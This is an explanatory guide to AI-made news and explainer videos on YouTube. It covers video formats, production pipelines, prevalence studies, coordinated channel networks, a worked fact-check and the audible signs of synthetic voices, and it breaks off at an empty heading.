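# How to tell AI-generated video and audio in news and on YouTube, and how viewers check that a presenter is human

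## What kinds of AI-made news and explainer video are there?

In AI-made video, a computer model produced some or all of the pictures, the voice or the words. News and explainer videos of this kind range from a synthetic voice reading over borrowed photographs to a computer-generated newsreader. Many appear on YouTube, which shares advertising money with the people who upload them. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, describes a network of channels that covered Russia's war in Ukraine. The channels used synthetic anchors, fabricated headlines and scripts from large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

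People call all of this "AI video", but makers use quite different methods, and a viewer who has learned to spot one may miss another.

### Five formats

The cheapest format is a montage of still pictures, stock clips and borrowed footage, narrated by a text-to-speech program, with no presenter on screen. Semafor's *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* describes AI-narrated videos announcing that GM and Ford were shutting plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades. A channel from the same wave, New York Reports, drew about 300,000 views with "Wells Fargo LEAVES to Florida", a video stitched from unrelated clips, according to The Next Web's *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (2026). A montage alone doesn't show that a video is AI-made, because the maker of a faceless channel, who never appears on screen, may write,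 narrate and edit everything by hand.

An AI presenter is a generated or animated figure that seems to talk to the camera. One example is "Chloe", who fronts the history channel Chloe VS History. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* notes that viewers easily mistake Chloe for a real person and that the scripts are also AI-generated. Advertisers use AI presenters too. The Spokesman-Review found at least half a dozen YouTube ads with generated news anchors or testimonials from made-up people, all for one company seeking people hurt in accidents. In politics, the New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with invented pro-Trump influencers, and a security analyst found nine more on YouTube, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*.

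Fully generated footage shows an event that no camera filmed. For example, the Pakistani channel "The AI World" posts generated scenes of catastrophic floods. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* points out that the channel covered similar themes with authentic footage before the AI boom and drew millions of views then as well.

Other videos copy real people. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, reports a rising trend of health videos that impersonate real doctors, alongside others that feature invented ones. The older word for a copy of a real person is "deepfake". *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) uses it for footage in which someone has put one person's face or body over another's, or altered a speaker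 to match different audio. A maker can also copy only the voice and play it over a montage, so this format overlaps with the first.

The last format is the hired presenter, a real person paid to read a script on camera under an invented identity. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) established that "William", a middle-aged man at a kitchen table whose YouTube videos have more than 14 million views, is an actor. His scripts appeared to come at least partly from a language model. Paying people to read such material predates AI-written scripts. Global News recalls a 2020 investigation of political YouTube channels, many of which used voiceover actors to read text scraped from fringe websites.

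### Five questions

"William" is played by a real actor, filmed on camera and speaking in his own voice. But no newsman of that name exists, and a machine probably wrote much of what he reads. "Is it AI?" has no good answer here because it combines five questions: is the voice human, are the pictures real, does the presenter exist, did a person write the script, and are the claims true? The table gives the usual answers for each format. "Open" means the format doesn't settle the question.

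| Format | Is the voice human? | Are the pictures real? | Does the presenter exist? | Did a person write the script? | Are the claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voiceover on a photo montage | No | Often, but they may show something else | No presenter | Open | Open |
| AI presenter | Usually not | Not the presenter; the background varies | No | Open | Open |
| Generated footage of an event | Open | No | Usually no presenter | Open | Open |
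| Copy of a real person | Usually not | Altered or generated | Yes, but the person never said this | Open | Open |
| Hired presenter with an AI-written script | Yes | Yes, of the presenter | The person does; the identity does not | No, or only in part | Open |

The second column of answers needs some care, because a genuine photograph can still mislead if it shows another bank, city or year. A viewer who finds that the clips in a montage are real has learned very little until they also know what the clips show.

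The last column is the same in every row, and this is where viewers most often go wrong, both by assuming that false video is AI-made and by assuming that AI-made video is false. Much false video contains no AI pictures. In Science Feedback's October 2025 sample from France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, only 19% of the misleading YouTube posts contained AI-generated images or video. AI-made material, in turn, is not always false. In *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "careless speech" for such material, meaning statements that resemble the truth but that nobody has checked against the world. Some of the science videos they examined made glaring mistakes, such as the claim that biochemistry "allows the sun to rise and set". Others were narrowly correct but left out a fact the student needed. One explained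 that the cytoskeleton keeps cells from collapsing, but did not mention that bacteria rely on a cell wall for this.

### How the tools work

A text-to-speech system converts written words into a sequence of speech sounds, predicts their pitch, timing and emphasis, and turns the result into audio. Its developers train it on many hours of recorded speech matched with transcripts. Voice cloning also uses a recording of a particular person. The system reduces that recording to a numerical description of the voice and generates new speech to match it, so a user can type any words and produce audio that sounds like that person saying them.

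Lip-synced avatars are made from a face and a soundtrack. The face can be a single photograph, a filmed actor or a generated image. A model produces mouth and jaw movements that match the sounds, and usually some blinking and nodding. The soundtrack can be synthetic speech or a recording of a human voice, even if the person on screen does not exist.

Text-to-video models generate a complete clip from a written description. Most current models start with random visual noise and remove it in many small steps, each guided by the description. They process the frames together, which helps objects keep their shape from one moment to the next. Image-to-video works in much the same way, except that the maker supplies a still picture and the model adds the motion. If the still is a genuine news photograph, the clip opens on a real event and continues with invented footage. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz,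 Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) treats the two as distinct methods alongside a third, outpainting, in which the model extends footage beyond the edges of the original frame.

Generated clips are short, which makes them hard to use for long videos. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used three tools to make clips that typically lasted 5 to 10 seconds. A ten-minute explainer would need 60 to 120 clips of that length, and a person or a program would have to match each one to the narration. Stock pictures take much less work, which probably explains why longer videos so often use them.

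### Hit rate and false alarm rate

A person or program that sorts videos into AI-made and genuine can mistake an AI-made video for a genuine one, or a genuine video for an AI-made one. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items correctly called AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items wrongly called AI.

A single accuracy figure hides both. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones, and the participants identified 60% correctly on average. With equal numbers of each kind,

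accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

and 60% is therefore compatible with very different viewers. A trusting group with a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% would score 60%. So would a suspicious group with 90% and 70%. The trusting group misses most of the fakes, while the suspicious one accuses most of the honest film-makers. A person who answers "AI" every time has a perfect hit rate and an accuracy of 50%.

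When AI-made items are rare, a larger share of the items a detector flags are false alarms. Text detectors are a convenient example because their error rates are easy to find. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that one such detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles and misses 0.6% of those written with GPT-4o. If 50 of 1,000 articles are AI-written, the detector would flag nearly all 50, along with about 40 of the 950 human-written ones, so more than four in ten flagged articles would be human-written.

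Researchers who know both rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

If this detector flagged 10% of a collection, the true share would be about 6%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies a more elaborate correction of this kind and estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. The uncorrected detector found substantially more AI text than the corrected model, even on pages that predate commercial language models.

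### How much of it there is

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2026 output of text-to-video services at 6.2 to 9.5 billion clips, of which Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion. The estimate combines figures that six providers disclose with the paper's own measurements of two more services. It leaves out talking-head avatars and counts all clips generated, whether or not anyone posted them, so it is a poor guide to what someone looking for news will see.

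Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure that. Staff opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts, the brief looping videos in YouTube's continuous feed. They classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI slop, which Kapwing defines as careless, low-quality material generated automatically to farm views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion. None of the first 16 videos contained any. Down (2025) reported in the Guardian article *Going down the tubes* that Kapwing also checked the 100 top trending channels in every country, about 15,000 in all, and found that 278 posted only AI slop. Those 278 channels, just under 2% of the total, had 221 million subscribers and more than 63 billion views between them.

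The 21% comes from a single run of recommendations to one new account. The 500 videos were not a random sample of YouTube, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 3.6 percentage points either way, does not apply. Each recommendation may have depended on how long the tester watched the previous video, and another new account might have been shown a quite different mix. All the videos were Shorts, so the figure does not carry over to longer explainers.

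The category is also loosely defined. Kapwing acknowledges that people use "slop" for unreviewed AI material, for reviewed material of minimal quality, and for everything AI-generated. It calls the same 104 videos "AI-generated" in the text of its original report and "AI brainrot" in its later one on TikTok. Jones and colleagues define slop by the absence of human care, whatever the video's quality or purpose, which would draw the line differently. Kapwing's staff sorted the videos by eye and published no hit rate or false alarm rate. Kapwing also makes AI-powered video tools, as The Decoder notes. This gives the company an interest in the result, though it is not obvious which way that would bias the findings.

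Kapwing did a newer count on TikTok in May 2026. Its staff classed 294 of the first 500 videos on a fresh account as slop, or 59%, though a subheading in the same report gives the figure as one in three. They also checked 10,742 videos under popular tags and found 35% slop in Science and Education and 33.5% in History, the categories closest to explainers. This time the definition explicitly included low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers, as well as obvious AI visuals. Kapwing did not repeat the YouTube test, so its claim that TikTok serves nearly three times as much slop as YouTube rests on counts made seven months apart.

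Journalists have also found high figures, but in small or unusual samples. In one of many sessions over several weeks, New York Times reporters watched a CoComelon video for children and then scrolled through recommended Shorts for 15 minutes. More than 40% of what they saw appeared to contain AI-generated visuals, according to The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). A 2025 Guardian analysis, cited by The Decoder, found that nearly one in ten of YouTube's fastest-growing channels posted only AI-generated content. That is about five times Kapwing's share among top trending channels, but channels that mass-produce videos aim for rapid growth, so they may be overrepresented in the Guardian's sample.

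Search results differ from feeds because the viewer has asked for something. Stanusch and colleagues, working for the research group AI Forensics, checked the top 30 results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and over 80% of the AI content they found was photorealistic. They checked only the visuals, so they would have counted a synthetic voice over genuine photographs as ordinary video.

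For explainers on YouTube, the most useful count comes from Jones and colleagues, who teach biomedical science and chemistry and don't sell video software. In February and March 2025 they searched for topics that medical students find hard, such as the urea cycle and ion channels, and judged the results by hand, with three reviewers watching every suspect video in full. They classed 47 of 814 videos (5.8%) as slop, 37 of them Shorts. Their totals imply a rate of about 13% among Shorts and under 2% (10 of 535) among standard-length videos. They warn that they probably undercounted, because their method caught only obvious AI videos. The share among standard-length videos is probably higher now, because text-to-video tools at the time either had no free version or limited free users to very short clips. How much higher is uncertain, since the later counts of YouTube feeds covered Shorts.

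## How is a video with a synthetic voice over photos made, and how is it traced?

People can make a photo-montage video without writing a script or taking a picture. Some use a separate program for each step, while others type an idea into a service that handles all of them. According to OpenAI's *Invideo AI enables anyone with an idea to produce high-quality videos* (2025), users of one such service, invideo, make more than 7 million videos a month and finish a full day's work in 30 minutes or less. OpenAI supplies the models and so has an interest in quoting flattering figures, but they give an idea of the scale of use.

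The method is older than chatbots. DFRLab's *#InfluenceForSale* describes channels with names like NEWS 247 and Military Times that copied DFRLab's own articles on the day they appeared. The channels turned the text into narration or subtitles, used the articles' pictures, and added generic music. Because the text was copied, anyone could find the original article by searching for a sentence from the narration. That search now often fails because a language model can write a new script on the same subject.

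### The production line

The maker starts with a topic. YouTube tutorials were already teaching people to get topics from a chatbot in 2024. *A Preliminary Exploration of YouTubers' Use of Generative-AI in Content Creation* (2024) describes one on making money from short videos, in which the YouTuber asks ChatGPT for six philosophy lessons by Socrates. In news, makers tend to choose whatever is drawing viewers that week. The investigative news site Indicator found a channel called Pak Gov Update that had posted amateurish videos about public pensions in Pakistan, which got at most 18,000 views each. The channel then switched to videos about the rapper Sean "Diddy" Combs, one of which got 113,000 views. Viewers can see such an abrupt change of subject in the channel's list of uploads unless the owner has deleted the old videos.

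A language model then writes the script. In the system OpenAI describes, one model plans the video, others search for material, and GPT-4.1 writes the text. Invented details can be a trace of this step. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) counted 17 videos that raised suspicions about the vote in Vancouver South, an electoral district that no longer existed under that name. DFRLab found no credible report of any irregularity in the district that replaced it, and thinks the language model may have made up the incident. Recycled wording is another trace. Within a few days, three channels posted videos about the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, with the same title and the same script, apart from a few words.

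A text-to-speech program reads the script in whatever language and accent the maker picks, and any trace of this step is in the sound.

Software then finds the pictures. invideo's *AI Faceless Video Generator* says the service searches more than 16 million stock images and videos to match the script. MoneyPrinterTurbo's *Installation & Deployment* guide describes a free program that collects clips, subtitles and music from a single keyword. Such software seldom has footage of the specific thing the script describes, so it looks for something similar. invideo's *Is there an AI that can generate 'faceless' 'magic' or 'illusion' explainer videos?* tells customers that the footage "will be illustrative, not literal". Another help page, *how can i make faceless film analysis videos*, gives the example of a program choosing a slow-moving car for a script about a car chase. The customer is supposed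 to notice and ask for a replacement, but a maker who produces several videos a day may not, leaving viewers with footage that doesn't match the narration.

The thumbnail, the small still that advertises the video, often comes from an image generator. Generators sometimes produce garbled lettering, which DFRLab found on channel banners in its Ukraine investigation. Makers also put claims in thumbnails that the videos never support. A Pak Gov Update thumbnail showed the rapper Jay-Z in tears above the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he never said. NBC News had already found similar doctored thumbnails in a January 2024 review of 12 channels about Black celebrities, as Media Matters reported at the time.

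A chatbot can also write the description under the video. It usually adds a remark before or after the text, and a careless maker pastes in the whole answer. The descriptions on at least one channel in the Ukraine network contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits.

The user exports a file from invideo and decides where to post it. Posting the same file to a second or third channel takes almost no extra work, but it can leave one channel's logo in another channel's video, or a sequence of upload dates that suggests the channels are connected. A story about Toronto building GlobalEye surveillance aircraft appeared on the channel Canada Pressroom on 5 March 2026, on NewsQuake on 6 March and on EconoJourney on 7 March, under almost the same title. *The Infinite Slop Machine* (Neylan, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of many examples from a large group of channels.

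### DFRLab's network of 26 channels

DFRLab found most of these traces together in the network of 26 channels it described in March 2026. The channels publish political news in English and Russian, often under names that include words like "news", "report" or "fact". Synthetic voices narrate most of the videos, and five channels also feature an AI-generated newsreader behind a digital desk. At the time of the analysis, the channels had a total of 1,965,892 subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views.

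The view count probably overstates the audience for the AI-made videos because it covers each channel's whole lifetime. Several channels date from the spring and summer of 2025, but the oldest dates from 2007. DFRLab suspects that someone converted the older channels into content farms in 2025, in which case some of the views came from their earlier videos. One channel has more than a billion views, over half the total, while the smallest has 13 subscribers.

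Many of the videos summarise real events, such as negotiations over the war in Ukraine or unrest in Iran. Others report things that never happened, in the same tone and with the same production quality. On 2 January 2026, a channel called Expert News falsely announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Other videos described strikes on military infrastructure in the Polish city of Rzeszów, for which DFRLab found no credible reporting. Spot checks are therefore unreliable, because a viewer who confirms the story about Iran still doesn't know whether the one about Rzeszów is true.

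The channels' branding and posting patterns are evidence that they belong together. Two of them, whose Russian names translate as "Word Power 360" and "Top Stories Now", used identical thumbnails, and some videos on the first still carried the branding of the second. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. Several focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched to Ukraine in parallel.

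DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the owners received advertising revenue. Twenty-three of the 26 channels were still active when it published its findings on 23 March 2026. A few had disappeared during its investigation, and new ones with the same characteristics had replaced them.

### Signs of AI and signs of a common owner

One person can make AI videos for a single channel, and a company with human writers can run 20 channels. Whether a video was made with AI is therefore a separate question from whether its channel is one of many run by the same operator, and few traces help answer both.

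| Trace | Evidence of AI use? | Evidence of a common owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot text in a description | Strong, but only for the description | None |
| Garbled lettering on a banner or thumbnail | Fairly strong, but only for that image | None |
| Visible logo of an AI video service | Strong for the editing; the user may have written the script | Weak, since such services have millions of users |
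| Pictures unrelated to the narration | Weak; careless editors do the same | None |
| Invented events or places | Weak; people invent things too | None |
| The same script, slightly reworded | Moderate | Moderate; one channel may have copied another |
| Another channel's branding inside the video | None | Fairly strong, unless someone stole the video |
| Channels created, paused or restarted together | None | Strong, especially when several coincide |

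Ordinary newsrooms also turned to Iran during the unrest there, so the parallel topic changes DFRLab found are weaker evidence than the simultaneous pauses, which have no obvious explanation in the news.

Similar videos can also have more than one explanation. Neylan and colleagues at Alliance4Europe, Internews Europe and Doublethink Lab examined at least 29 channels and data on more than 7,300 videos from March to December 2025. Most of the videos appeared to come from the service invideo, and many still showed its logo. Many were nearly identical, and the researchers suggest that the operators may have entered one prompt repeatedly and posted each slightly different result. That is plausible, but two strangers who gave the same service the same headline might also get similar videos.

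Neylan and colleagues' evidence for common ownership is uneven. Five channels, with names such as Alert Hub Updates and Pulse Point Updates, all date from 23 June 2025 and posted their first videos at almost the same time two days later, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. For a second group of 20 channels, aimed mostly at Canadians, the researchers' strongest indicator is that all of them date from 2025, which must also be true of many unrelated channels. The second group's shared stories and posting habits add support, but the evidence is still weaker than for the first five.

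Even good evidence that channels share an owner does not show the owner's motive. Some of the channels reported clashes between Philippine and Malaysian warships that both navies denied. Neylan and colleagues could not tell whether the operators wanted money or political influence, and found no conclusive link to any state. One of their hypotheses is that the operators are building up channels that YouTube will recommend, to use later for propaganda. Nothing they report rules out the simpler explanation that the operators publish stories about warships because those stories get views.

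The Canadian case that DFRLab reported in July 2025 involved more channels, 42, but drew far fewer views, just over five million. YouTube suspended most of the channels during the investigation. Indicator found 26 channels that posted about 900 videos on Combs over 12 months. The videos drew nearly 70 million views, or roughly 78,000 each. Indicator counted only views of these videos, so its total is a better measure of the audience for this material than DFRLab's 1.8 billion. In a separate investigation of courtroom and police videos, Indicator attributed over 1.7 billion views to 24 channels that posted AI-generated content "exclusively or primarily", so that total may include some views of other material.

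### A worked check: Wells Fargo "leaves" California

In August 2026 Semafor investigated channels that announce the economic collapse of states run by Democrats. In January President Trump had posted two clips from one such channel, which falsely reported that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. The Wells Fargo video on the channel New York Reports is good to practice on because Semafor identified what went into it.

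The first step is to write down each claim in the title, "Governor of California SHOCKED as Wells Fargo LEAVES to Florida Taking 16 Billion". The claims are that the bank is leaving California, that it is going to Florida, that it is taking 16 billion (presumably dollars) with it, and that Governor Gavin Newsom is shocked. Listing them separately matters because a viewer who confirms one can easily feel that they have confirmed the rest.

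The second step is to search for the event using the plain facts, without the title's dramatic wording. In this case there was a real event. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo to Move Wealth Headquarters to West Palm Beach* (2026) reported in January that the bank was moving the headquarters of its wealth-management business to Florida, where it had leased 50,000 square feet of office space. Bloomberg still described the bank itself as based in San Francisco. The wealth-management headquarters was moving from New York, not California, according to iHeart's *Wells Fargo Wealth Management Headquarters Relocates To Palm Beach County* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo to Move Wealth Headquarters to West Palm Beach* (2026) reported that about 100 people would relocate, mostly senior executives. Many of the unit's other leaders were to stay in New York, St. Louis and Charlotte, according to a statement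 quoted in *Wells Fargo becomes first major bank to relocate wealth operations headquarters*.

The "16 Billion" probably also comes from Bloomberg's article. The wealth business had revenue of $16 billion the previous year, about a fifth of the bank's total, and that revenue does not leave a state when 100 executives change offices.

The same search can also mislead a viewer into thinking that the video was broadly right. Buildremote's *Wells Fargo Wealth & Investment Management Leaves California for Florida*, an entry in a list of corporate relocations, gives "California" as the place of departure and 12,000 as the number of employees, but the sentence it quotes as its source mentions only Florida. Counting the pages that agree doesn't solve this, because they may share a source. iHeart, for example, takes its figure of 100 employees from Bloomberg. It is better to find the earliest report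 and check whom it names as its source. Here, Bloomberg names Barry Sommers, the head of the wealth business, as its source for the lease.

The third step is a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. The viewer pauses the video after each cut, takes a screenshot, and submits it. The thumbnail is worth submitting too. TinEye, a company that runs such a service, recommends sorting the matches by "Oldest", because the earliest copy often leads to the original context or the photographer. Its "Compare" feature highlights objects that someone has added or removed. YouTube has since taken down New York Reports, so viewers can no longer try this on the channel's own copy of the video. Semafor's description suggests the search would have turned up stock images, clips from local news, customers walking into a bank, and people moving out of an apartment complex. For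 a news clip, typing the station's name and the caption into an ordinary search engine may be quicker.

The fourth step is to compare the pictures with the narration, and the easiest way is to watch with the sound off. The maker had combined unrelated local stories, including one about a Wells Fargo branch closing in Iowa. The footage of that branch shows only that it closed, and the footage of people leaving the apartment complex shows only that somebody moved. The thumbnail implied that Newsom had said "We are so Fucked!", but many news outlets would have reported a governor saying that about a bank.

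The last step is to open the channel's other uploads. The channel claimed in one video that Target had closed all its stores in New York, though some were still open, and in another that JPMorgan had left New York for good, though its global headquarters are there. The titles follow a formula in which a politician loses his composure because a company has left. None of this proves that the Wells Fargo video is false, but it shows how little checking the channel usually does. After Semafor sent YouTube a list of this and similar channels, YouTube confirmed that it had removed them for breaking its rules against spam.

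The check never established whether the narrator was human. Semafor described the JPMorgan video as full of AI narration, but thought the narration in some of the channel's later videos appeared to be real. Tani reported that video makers elsewhere have since hired actors to appear on screen. The five steps work in all these cases because they don't depend on the voice.

### What image search cannot find

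A reverse image search typically reduces each picture in its index to a numerical fingerprint, does the same with the picture the user submits, and returns the closest matches. TinEye says it can find a copy that someone has cropped, resized, recoloured or slightly rotated, which makes it good for exposing recycled photographs. Snopes describes a false celebrity story that used a photograph of the actor Mark Wahlberg. PolitiFact had identified the photograph as an unrelated picture from 2017. TinEye cannot recognise what a picture shows, so it will not find a second photograph of the same building.

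A reverse image search can't find earlier copies of a newly generated picture because none exist. If the picture has already circulated, the search may find other copies, which can show roughly when it first appeared, though usually not how someone made it.

The absence of any match in a reverse image search is only a weak sign that a picture is AI-generated, though a research guide from NYU suggests treating it as a warning. A frame from the maker's own camera has no match either, nor does a news photograph that the search engine has not indexed yet. Editing can also hide a match that does exist. *Robustness of Reverse Image Search Engines in the Era of AI-generated Media* (Frick, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found several shortcomings in how current engines handle altered and generated pictures. Google Lens also returns pictures that merely look similar, so a viewer may take a photograph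 of a different bank branch for confirmation.

A match from a stock library does not by itself show that a video is AI-generated, because news organisations use stock pictures, and so do people who make faceless channels by hand. Some of these people say that YouTube's campaign against AI slop has penalised them too, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. TinEye similarly advises, in its tutorial on checking profile photos, that a match does not by itself mean the profile is fake. If the match is a generic stock picture, it does not show the event in the narration. However, stock libraries also sell news photographs, which may show the event and whose captions normally give a place and a date.

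Some newer explainers contain no photographs. In the autumn of 2026, after the release of the language model Opus 5.5, many makers began asking a model to write a program that draws every frame as moving graphics. Zou and Xu (2026) describe in *After One-Click Video* how quickly the technique spread, though platforms have published no figures. These videos contain no borrowed clips for an image search to match, and they don't have the flaws of a video generator because they weren't made with one.

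Zou's team, which has made short professional videos for more than ten years, used to spend five days on a five-minute science video. It can now make three to five a day if Zou checks each one, or about twenty if they only have to look good. By that estimate, checking cuts daily output by at least three quarters, so a maker who is paid per view has a strong reason to skip it. The graphics look just as polished without checking, but a viewer can still write down the claim, search for the event and look through the channel's other uploads.

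## Can listeners hear that a voice is synthetic?

Listeners can sometimes hear that a voice is synthetic, but mostly when something goes wrong. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* begins with a reporter who plays long history videos to fall asleep. At about 3 a.m., a strange noise from a two-hour video about how medieval peasants survived the cold woke the reporter. An hour and 15 minutes in, the narrator, who had a fake British accent, finished a sentence about Anne Boleyn, let out a long "FEEEE" and went straight on to the American colonies. The video had 2.3 million views, and anyone who stopped watching after an hour would have missed this clue.

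### Why synthetic voices stopped sounding robotic

People who expect a synthetic voice to sound robotic are listening for an older technology. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) starts the modern history in the late 1990s, with systems that cut up hours of recordings of one speaker and joined the pieces in a new order. Automated phone lines and the first versions of Siri and Alexa used these systems. Listeners could often hear the joins in early versions, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026).

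A rival method generated speech from statistical averages. But the average of all the ways to say a sentence may be a way nobody would say it, and the results were muffled or buzzy, with flat intonation. From 2016, starting with Google's WaveNet, neural networks learned to generate the sound wave itself. Many current systems also pick one plausible reading at random instead of averaging. This sounds much more natural, but the same text comes out differently each time and occasionally comes out wrong. King, who revised the report in November 2026, notes that the newest systems make some errors that the previous generation did not. A listener today can therefore expect occasional slips in an otherwise convincing voice.

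### What causes the audible signs

A synthetic voice may stress the wrong word because the text doesn't show which word to stress. In "I like apples", a speaker may stress any of the three words, depending on what they mean. A program that averages these readings will stress none of the words clearly, and one that picks at random may pick the wrong one. Listeners do notice the wrong stress. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) deliberately caused the error by putting quotation marks around minor grammatical words, and its raters agreed fairly well on which recordings had it (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

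Current systems still differ in how well they handle pauses, emphasis and rhythm. In a test by the developers of one system, *TontaubeV1* (2026), 40 listeners compared it with a competitor on these qualities and preferred it in 281 of 400 pairs. Both systems used the same cloned voice. The test included no human reader, so it doesn't show whether listeners would have recognised either voice as synthetic.

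Uniform pacing over long stretches has a related cause. A person who understands a script slows down for the difficult part and hurries through an aside. A program that processes a short passage at a time has little information about which part of an hour-long script matters most. Makers can now correct the pacing by hand. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts plain-language instructions about speed, emotion and style. The system ranked first on the independent Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. King also mentions that some systems say the same phrase in a nearly identical way on separate occasions, which no human can do. This is hard to use as a test on YouTube because many people record their greeting once and paste it into every video.

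Misread names, numbers and abbreviations come from the step that turns written text into words to pronounce. A program may read "Wed 1st" as "wed first" instead of "Wednesday the first", pronounce "Polish" like the verb "polish", or pronounce a name such as Buccleuch (roughly "buh-CLOO") as it is spelled. Older commercial systems handled many such cases with handwritten rules and pronunciation dictionaries. Some recent systems are trained only on recordings and transcripts, without these aids, so they make what King calls "silly errors" that the older ones would have avoided.

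These errors are still common in difficult text. Xiang and colleagues tested six systems on dates, sums of money, abbreviations, codes and formulas. The best, their own, read 65.7% of the English cases correctly. It scored 82.8% on money, 59.4% on abbreviations and 45.1% on formulas, units and symbols. The test used deliberately hard cases and left out commercial competitors such as ElevenLabs, so an ordinary news script should cause far fewer errors. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) found numbers and dates the hardest category, and suggests that they can make a system repeat itself or produce audio of abnormal length. Long sentences without numbers or dates often caused no trouble. A viewer can therefore test a narrator by skipping to a passage full of dates, sums and foreign names.

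Breaths are a poor clue. Synthetic speech contains them only if the model learned them from its training recordings or the maker asked for them, but asking is now easy. In the system that Xiang and colleagues describe, the user can insert a tag for breathing, sighing, coughing or laughter at a chosen point in the script. Evenly spaced breaths could come from careless use of such tags, but a human narrator whose sentences are all about the same length will also breathe at regular intervals.

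Synthetic speech can lack room sound because many systems learn from studio recordings. Others learn from podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos, and King warns that these may reproduce background noise from their training data at random. Some cloning systems also copy the acoustics of the sample they receive, so a clone made from a recording in a kitchen may sound as if it is in a kitchen. Xiang and colleagues trained theirs to produce clean speech from noisy or echoing samples. Current systems can therefore produce speech with or without background sound, and a maker can add noise afterwards.

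Sudden glitches often occur because the newest models generate speech one fragment at a time, each based on the text and the fragments so far, and must also predict when to stop. If that prediction fails, the speech may break off early or continue with meaningless speech-like sounds. The "FEEEE" in the history video fits this explanation well, because it came between the end of one passage and the start of the next, though 404 Media does not give a cause. Other designs sometimes lose their place in the text and skip or repeat words. Developers can catch many of these failures by running speech recognition on the output and discarding any version whose words don't match the script, but this check doesn't detect wrong stress. According to King, the check is standard practice, though papers rarely mention it.

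### How well listeners do with short clips

The best test of a widely used commercial service is by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They recorded 220 people and used ElevenLabs to clone each voice from two short recordings. In one experiment, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the AI-generated clips but also labelled 32.6% of the real ones as AI-generated, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. In the other experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker. When the clips were of two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time.

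The clips lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones. Explainers are mostly read from scripts, so synthetic voices in them are probably harder to detect.

The same paper compares the clues that the most and least accurate listeners used. The least accurate fifth relied on breathing as much as on inflection, while the most accurate fifth mentioned the pace of speech more often. Many participants also listened for background noise, but the researchers found no significant link between the amount of noise and accuracy. Everyone correctly identified six of the recordings, all of them real and five of them unscripted. These six contained background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah".

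Hesitations such as "uh" and "um" don't help listeners recognize a human voice if the script for a synthetic voice includes them too. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls. Two men read half of them, and the speech service Play.ht generated the other half from the same scripts, including every "uh" and "um". Listeners took pauses, fillers and breaths as signs of a human, and smooth or monotonous delivery as a sign of AI. But the synthetic voices also used fillers, and some of the men's recordings were monotonous. For five of the eight human recordings, more listeners answered "AI" than "human".

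The listeners tested by Bhatti and colleagues probably could not tell the human and synthetic voices apart, since a measure comparing their hit rates with their false alarm rates came out near zero. Bhatti and colleagues also report an accuracy of 37.5% and call it worse than random guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who answered "unsure" every time would score zero without being fooled once. With only 22 listeners, two human speakers and two synthetic voices, the result may also reflect those particular voices more than synthetic speech in general.

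*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners could not accurately tell clones from genuine recordings and tended to call the clones human. Overall, the clones did not sound more human than real people, but a few sounded more human than the person they copied.

### What listeners notice without reporting it

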